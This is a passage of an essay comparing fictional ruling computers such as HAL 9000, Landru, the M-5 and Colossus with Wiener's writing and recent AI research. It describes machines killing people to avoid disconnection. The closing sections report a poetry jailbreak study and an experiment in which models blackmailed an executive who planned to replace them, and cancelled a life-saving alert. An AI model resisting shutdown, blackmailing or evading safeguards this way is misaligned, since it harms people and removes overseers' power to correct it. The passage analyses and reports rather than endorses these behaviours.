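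Arthur C. Clarke's novel of the same name does explain HAL's behavior. HAL knows the true purpose of the voyage and has orders to hide it from Bowman and Poole, though its general task is to report information accurately. Clarke calls this "the conflict between truth, and concealment of truth" in a passage that the philosopher Daniel Dennett (2020) quotes in *Did HAL Commit Murder?* HAL begins to make errors that it would deny making. When it is threatened with disconnection, which it understands as a state of unconsciousness it cannot imagine, it decides to defend itself and finish the mission alone, under orders meant for an extreme emergency. According to LIMSWiki's *HAL (robot)*, Clarke's reasoning is that HAL would no longer have to lie once the crew were dead.

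Stanley Kubrick gave a different cause in an interview with Joseph Gelmis in *The Film Director as Superstar*. He said that HAL had an emotional crisis because it "could not accept evidence of his own fallibility". He thought a computer that was cleverer than people and learned from experience would inevitably develop something like fear, love, hate and envy, and could have a nervous breakdown. He also said the book differs from the film because Clarke wrote it from the script material and some early footage, before seeing the finished version. Kubrick found the differences interesting and saw the two works as separate attempts at the same basic story.

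The film leaves room for both accounts. The Take's *Why Does HAL Breakdown and Become Hostile to Humans in “2001”?* notes, in support of Kubrick's explanation, that HAL insists no computer of its kind has ever made an error. But HAL also tells Bowman early on that it cannot shake off a suspicion that there are odd things about the mission, which sounds like a machine edging towards a subject it has orders to avoid. A recorded briefing later reveals that HAL knew the mission's purpose while Bowman and Poole did not. The cause Clarke gives is therefore present in the film, but no character connects it to the killings.

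Clarke's HAL fits the takeover view better than Kubrick's. In Kubrick's account, something in HAL's mind breaks down, and a more stable computer might have admitted its error and carried on. In Clarke's, officials cause the trouble by giving HAL two orders it cannot reconcile. Dennett, who considers how a court might judge HAL, sees a possible defence in this. He argues that if HAL believed its disconnection would ruin the mission, it faced the same dilemma as a person who valued that mission above everything else. He adds that Bowman removes HAL's memory units without destroying them, and that the trainers may never have told HAL it could be woken again. Telling it might have calmed its fear for itself, but not its fear that the mission could fail while it was switched off.

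### Landru, the M-5 and the war computers

*Star Trek* showed American television audiences several ruling computers before Kubrick's film opened. In "The Return of the Archons", first broadcast on 9 February 1967, Captain James Kirk of the starship *Enterprise* visits Beta III, a planet of placid people who say they belong to "the body". Robed lawgivers seize people who resist and take them to a machine that leaves them smiling and obedient. The planet's ruler, Landru, appears as a projection and boasts of a world without hate, fear, conflict, disease or crime. Kirk and his first officer, Spock, fire at the wall behind the projection and find a computer.

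The real Landru was a leader who brought peace after an age of war, and he probably programmed the computer to preserve it. Keith DeCandido, reviewing the episode in Reactor's *Star Trek The Original Series Rewatch* (2015), calls it dreadful, partly because the script never explains why these peaceful people riot from six in the evening until six the next morning during a festival. He is right about the script, but its central idea is good. A living Landru might have seen what his peace had done to people and changed his mind. The computer defines the good as peace, order and tranquility, and still enforces that definition long after Landru's death, when no one can ask him what he meant.

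Landru alters the minds of the people on Beta III directly, so their contentment is no evidence that they accept its rule. They did not drift into obedience by small steps that seemed sensible, although their life looks like the submission view. Kirk's refusal confuses the lawgivers as much as a man who calls himself free confuses Alphaville's scientist. The arrangement is gentler in "The Apple", from 13 October 1967, where villagers feed a machine called Vaal and it keeps them healthy and young.

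The dangerous computer in "The Ultimate Computer", broadcast on 8 March 1968, belongs to Kirk's own side. His superiors install the M-5 on the *Enterprise* for a war game and leave him only twenty crew. It recommends a landing party without Kirk or the ship's doctor, listing both as non-essential, and fights a mock battle faster than any human crew could. The visiting commodore then calls Kirk "Captain Dunsel", using academy slang for a part that serves no purpose. The original story, by the mathematician Laurence Wolfe, was mostly about the machine and its inventor. Torie Atkinson and Eugene Myers's *Star Trek Re-Watch* (2010) credits the scriptwriter D. C. Fontana with adding Kirk's fear of losing his job as a comment on mechanization. National unemployment was low by 1968, but the worry behind the automation scare had survived.

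The M-5 soon destroys a harmless freighter, kills a crewman who tries to unplug it, and turns real weapons on the ships in the next exercise. Its inventor, Richard Daystrom, has copied patterns from his own brain into it. He made a great discovery when he was young and has been trying to equal it ever since. Anderson's *Star Trek (1966-69)* blames his unstable personality for the machine's violence, as the episode does. But the M-5 tells Kirk that it "must survive so man may be protected" from dangerous work in space, and a stable inventor could have built a machine that reasoned this way. It also fires on the other ships because it does not know the battle is a game, which has nothing to do with Daystrom's temperament.

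In the Star Trek episode "A Taste of Armageddon", broadcast on 23 February 1967, the planets Eminiar VII and Vendikar have been at war for five centuries and now fight entirely by simulation. Computers calculate where the imaginary bombs have fallen and who would have died, and those people report to disintegration chambers. A young woman, Mea, tells Kirk that she is one of them and must report by noon the next day. No computer has seized power, but if people refuse to report, the treaty allows Vendikar to attack with real weapons, which would destroy the cities as well as the people.

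This episode fits the submission view, although obeying the computers kills people. The computers only calculate, and people carry out the results because they have come to accept them as fair. Mea's obedience is partly reasonable, since refusing could kill far more people than obeying. Dubarle had feared a similar choice between ruin and cooperation with the plan. Kirk objects that both sides have made war so clean that they no longer have a reason to end it. DeCandido agrees in his *Star Trek The Original Series Rewatch* (2015), though he admits that the Eminians' defence sounds reasonable at first. Obedience is not entirely voluntary, because the head of the council sends guards after Kirk's crew when they refuse to die as scheduled.

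### Bad goals, conflicting orders and copied flaws

Colossus and Landru both pursue peace, a good but incomplete goal, because nobody told them how much freedom people should keep. A test of obedience might not expose this flaw, since Colossus could obey every order until one conflicted with its goal. In Clarke's version, HAL's superiors could have removed the conflict between its orders by telling Bowman and Poole the truth. If the M-5 did inherit its violence from Daystrom, somebody should have examined him as carefully as the machine.

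The takeover view depends most on the first kind of fault, a goal that leaves out something important. A better-run project might avoid contradictory orders or a troubled inventor, but it is much harder to write down everything that matters before giving up control, especially when the people writing the goal disagree about what peace is for. But a bad goal does little harm in a machine that can only print advice. The danger comes from giving the machine control of missiles, and it is unclear whether any government would do that.

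Anderson calls the film's critique "so obvious and implausible at its center as to be disarmingly ineffectual", because viewers have to accept that both superpowers gave computers irrevocable control of their weapons, that the President was complacent about it, and that hardly anyone doubted the scientists. He also complains that the scientists escape blame, and that such a machine was nowhere near possible in 1970.

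Some of this criticism is too harsh. Forbin spends much of the film plotting against his own creation, and he says that *Frankenstein* ought to be required reading for all scientists. The technology was far off, although computers had begun to exchange data over a network only months before the film opened. But Anderson makes a good point about the handover. The President gives away the power to destroy the world with no visible debate. Jones's novel is more convincing here because Forbin at least objects.

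The best reply is that nuclear strategy gave governments a reason to want this kind of machine. A threat to retaliate works only if the enemy believes it, and an enemy might gamble that a president would hesitate or die in the first attack. With a computer that nobody can recall, retaliation doesn't depend on the president, so the feature of Colossus that looks most foolish also makes it a strong deterrent. Kubrick had already used this logic in *Dr. Strangelove* (1964), in which the Soviet Union builds a doomsday device that nobody can switch off. He told Gelmis that he had planned a serious film about accidental nuclear war until he noticed that the ideas he kept rejecting as ludicrous were the most truthful.

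Many people in the audience would also have known the opposite danger from Eugene Burdick and Harvey Wheeler's bestselling novel *Fail-Safe*, in which a technical failure sends American bombers to attack Moscow. The *Saturday Evening Post* serialized it in October 1962, during the Cuban Missile Crisis. Anyone who remembered that month could understand why the film's President says that human beings can no longer risk mistakes, and why a machine might make a worse one.

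This reply shows that the temptation was real, but not that a government would have given in to it. The American strategist Herman Kahn had described a computer-triggered doomsday machine in 1960 and rejected it, largely because nobody could control it. The film would be more believable if its leaders gave up control in stages, letting the computer first detect an attack, then choose the targets, and finally launch the missiles, each time to save a few minutes.

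## Where the stories disagree, and what later evidence shows

The machines in these stories differ in what they control, whether they want anything, and how people get free of them, if they do.

| Story | What the machine controls | Aims of its own? | Who gave it power | How its rule ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The Machine Stops" | Air, food, housing and communication | No | People, over generations | It breaks down and nobody can mend it |
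| *Player Piano* (EPICAC XIV) | Production, prices and the number of jobs | No | Government and industry | It survives a revolt |
| *Alphaville* (Alpha 60) | A city and its language | Unclear | Von Braun and the technocrats | A riddle disables it |
| *Star Trek* (Landru) | The minds of a planet's people | Only the peace its maker wanted | The original Landru | Kirk argues it into destroying itself |
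| *Star Trek* (M-5) | A starship | Its own survival | Kirk's superiors | Kirk argues it into shutting down |
| *2001* (HAL 9000) | A spaceship | Disputed | The mission's planners | Bowman disconnects it |
| *Colossus* | Nuclear weapons, then the world | Disputed | The American President | It doesn't end |

Alpha 60 is the hardest computer to classify. In a speech that Watkin quotes, it tells Caution that ordinary people are unworthy of their position in the world and must be "destroyed, which is to say, transformed". This sounds like an aim, though Alpha 60 may only be voicing von Braun's opinion. Either way, *Alphaville* fits the submission view less closely than Forster's story does, because Forster's Machine has no opinions about people.

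### Is the danger the machine or its owners?

Norbert Wiener gave two answers to this question. The earlier one is his reply to Dubarle's article on the governing machine, in the 1954 edition of *The Human Use of Human Beings* (first published in 1950). Wiener did not expect Dubarle's machine to take control of humanity by itself, because it was "far too crude and imperfect". He feared that one group of people would use such machines to control the rest. He also feared that leaders might govern without the machine, using methods just as narrow and indifferent to people. He thought this had already begun, since planners on both sides of the Cold War were basing policy on game theory.

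Wiener added that machines could not yet cope with the wide range of human behaviour, so a machine could dominate only a society in which the differences between individuals had disappeared. Alphaville's rulers are producing such a society by deleting words and killing people who show emotion, as when they shoot a man for weeping. The people who remain are easier to predict. Any ruler who relies on a machine's forecasts has a reason to make people more alike, because the forecasts are then more likely to come true.

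By May 1960 Wiener was more worried about the machine itself. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) rejected the common assumption that a machine can produce only what its makers put into it, and that they can therefore always step in. He used a checkers program from IBM to show why.

A simple program of this kind scores each legal move on factors such as pieces won and freedom to move, gives each factor a weight, and plays the move with the highest total. A learning program also reviews its past games from time to time, works out which weights would have best matched the wins, and uses those from then on. After ten to twenty hours of play and training, it could beat its programmer, who had chosen the factors but could no longer predict how it would play.

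Speed makes this worse, because people may work out what a machine is doing only after it has finished. Wiener imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner goes bankrupt because he learns six months too late that he should have stopped production.

He then applied the same reasoning to nuclear war. A machine would have to learn from war games, because enough real nuclear wars to train it would probably wipe out humanity. If the rules for winning left out something the country cared about, the machine might win on points "at the cost of every interest we have at heart", including national survival.

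The two answers differ mostly because the machines had changed. In the 1954 edition, Wiener thought it too early to build a chess machine that learned, but by 1960 he could point to a checkers program that did. In the preface to the 1961 second edition of *Cybernetics*, he wrote that automata he had "barely forecast" in 1948 had "come into their own". His opinions had changed less than the two answers suggest, since a few pages after his reply to Dubarle he already warns that a machine able to learn would not necessarily make decisions its owners would accept.

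The two answers call for different remedies. If the owners are the danger, people can try to replace them. A different board could use EPICAC to keep people in work, and nothing in the computer would prevent this. But once Colossus controls the missiles, electing a better President would not help. Before that point, people would have needed to give Colossus the right goal and keep a way to stop it.

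Wiener brought the two dangers together in *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964). He described a "gadget worshiper" who likes machines partly because he can blame them for a dangerous decision. He expected the official who pushed the button in the next atomic war to soothe his conscience this way. The President in Jones's novel, who is glad to be rid of his burden, is a good example. Wiener also doubted that fail-safe devices were enough, since engineers can only design them against dangers they have recognized. I think this is his most useful argument for reading *Colossus*, where the promised safeguard covers an accidental attack, but nobody has considered that the machine might resist being unplugged.

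### Can anything human defeat it?

Caution beats Alpha 60 with a riddle. He describes something that never changes by day or night, whose past represents its future, and which advances in a straight line yet comes full circle. He says that if Alpha 60 finds the answer, it will destroy itself, because it will have become his brother. As the computer fails, Godard switches to negative images. Caution shoots von Braun and drives away with Natacha, who slowly finds the words "Je vous aime" ("I love you"), the last in the film.

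The other citizens stagger along the corridors and cling to the walls, because they have depended on Alpha 60 so completely that they can barely walk without it. Caution does not stop to help them.

Godard presented *Alphaville* as a contest between poetry and planning. Watkin objects that this assumes one must shrink as the other grows, as Plato assumed when he banished the poets from his ideal state. The film does not support that assumption, since Caution relies on cars and guns, and Alpha 60 talks in a poetic style. Caution also quotes Pascal, who both wrote about the terror of infinite space and built a calculating machine. Watkin adds that a little poetry may even help people tolerate a technological society by letting them feel that they are resisting it.

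This objection is strong against Godard's account of the film but weaker against the scenes with Natacha. Poetry gives her words for something she could not say before, which it can do whether or not it is opposed to computers.

Captain Kirk defeats the computer Landru with logic, whereas Caution uses verse. Kirk and Spock start from Landru's own idea of the good and persuade it that there is no life without creativity, that it has stifled creativity, and that it is therefore the evil it must destroy. Landru then smokes and explodes. DeCandido, in Reactor, rightly finds nothing in the argument that should convince a computer, since Landru could have replied that creativity was no part of its instructions.

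The M-5's defeat is a little more believable because its inventor gave it his own beliefs. Kirk gets it to agree that it has committed murder and that the penalty is death, and it shuts down. This leaves the *Enterprise* defenceless in front of ships with orders to destroy it. Kirk keeps his shields down and gambles that the commodore, who knows him, will not fire on a ship that has stopped fighting. The commodore spares the crew.

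Force works more often. Bowman gets back into his ship through an emergency airlock and pulls out HAL's memory units while HAL tells him it is afraid. Kirk wrecks the war computers on Eminiar VII, leaving the planet's council to choose between a real war and peace talks. In "The Apple", the *Enterprise* fires on Vaal until Vaal's power runs out.

The builders of Colossus designed it so that it couldn't be stopped so simply. After the attempt to overload it fails, Forbin's colleagues secretly try to disarm its missiles, but Colossus detects this plan too and detonates two warheads in their silos. The film ends after Colossus predicts that Forbin will come to love it and he answers "Never".

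Nobody defeats Forster's Machine either. It fails because the apparatus that mends everything else breaks down, and no one knows how to mend that. The air turns foul, the lights go out, and Kuno and Vashti die together, though he takes comfort in the people he has seen living on the surface. In *Player Piano* the rebels capture Ilium and smash far more than their leaders intended. Soon afterwards, Bud Calhoun is repairing a drinks machine at the railway station in front of a delighted crowd, and the leaders give themselves up. Vonnegut's ending poses the harder problem, because his people, unlike Forster's, can rebuild their machines and enjoy doing it.

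Current AI systems do not support the idea that a paradox can destroy a computer. A chatbot produces its reply a piece at a time and does not have to resolve a contradiction before it continues. If asked whether "this sentence is false" is true, it will usually explain the problem. Poems do not stop it either, and chatbots now write verse on request, although Wiener thought in 1964 that any computer would have to reject the material of poems "as formless".

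However, poetry can get past a chatbot's safeguards. In *Adversarial Poetry* (2025), Bisconti and colleagues tested harmful requests written as verse on twenty-five models. Their handwritten poems got the models to give forbidden answers about 62% of the time. This is almost the reverse of Caution's victory, since the poem helps a person with bad intentions use the machine. It is closer to the danger Wiener described in his reply to Dubarle.

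### Would the rule be bad if it kept its promises?

Colossus tells humanity that people will lose only "the emotion of pride", and that being ruled by a machine is better than being ruled by other people. The film ends before viewers can find out whether Colossus would keep its promise to end famine and disease.

In "The Apple", Vaal has kept its word to the villagers for thousands of years and controls the weather for them. According to Reactor, Spock points out that the villagers are healthy and happy, and he finds their society orderly. McCoy answers that nothing has changed there in millennia and calls this stagnation in the service of a piece of metal. Vaal forbids love, and the villagers have no children because nobody needs replacing.

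McCoy's argument depends on change being good in itself, which a contented villager might deny. A better argument is that the villagers' peaceful life depends on Vaal never ordering violence, and they have no means of refusing if it does. When Vaal decides that the visitors are dangerous, it orders the men to kill them. The men have never killed anyone, so their leader, Akuta, shows them how by smashing a fruit with a stick, and they obey. Colossus's subjects would be in the same position even if it cured every disease.

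Kirk says that the villagers deserve a choice in how they live, but he destroys Vaal without asking them, while Akuta begs to be allowed to feed it. Afterwards, Spock still doubts that this was right. DeCandido partly supports him by asking how people with no idea how to look after themselves would survive. Alphaville's staggering citizens raise the same problem. Even when it is wrong to put people under a machine's care, switching the machine off overnight can also be wrong.

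### What present research adds

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue for something close to the submission view. They point out that economies and states serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because these systems need human work. About 60% of American national income has gone to labour for over a century, and workers spend their pay on what they want. If AI does the work more cheaply, firms that keep people in charge will lose to firms that don't, and most income will no longer go to workers. A state that taxes AI profits will have less reason to listen to its citizens. Companies can then use their growing wealth to influence laws and culture, which makes the change harder to reverse. None of this requires an AI to seek power. People might stay comfortable while losing their say over what the economy is for, much as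 they do in Ilium.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that such accounts leave out resistance. In his view, they describe feedback that worsens the danger but none that limits it, and they show a society moving towards disaster without serious opposition. Kulveit and colleagues do ask whether people would notice the danger and stop it, and answer that pressure in one area undermines efforts in another. Jedlička's objection still has force, because people often organize against a technology before it has caused its worst harm. It also applies to Forster, whose characters hardly resist at all. It applies less to Vonnegut, who includes riots and a revolution and makes them fail for reasons specific to them.

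The closest evidence for the takeover view comes from experiments. Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* study (June 2025) put sixteen models from several developers in charge of email at invented companies. In one test, the model had a goal to pursue, and the emails showed that an executive planned to replace it that afternoon and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed him in 96% of trials, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. In a more contrived test, the executive was trapped in an overheating server room, and most of the models cancelled the emergency alert that could have saved him. Directly instructing the models not to do such things made this behavior less common but did not stop it.

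The case closely resembles HAL's, down to the private conversation that reveals the plan. The results weaken one objection to the takeover stories, that a machine would harm people only if it were malicious or its programmer wanted it to. They don't show how often a model would behave this way in ordinary work. The researchers designed the situations to leave few good options, and Anthropic knew of no such case in real use. Claude Opus 4 also blackmailed far more often when it stated that the situation was real (55%) than when it stated that it was a test (6.5%). Developers have since replaced these models, so the percentages describe the systems of mid-2025.

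The tests also don't show whether a model fears being switched off, as Kubrick thought HAL would. Some of the behaviour may be imitation, because models learn from enormous amounts of human writing, including many stories about computers that refuse to be disconnected. The executive in the server room would be in the same danger even if the model were only imitating those stories.
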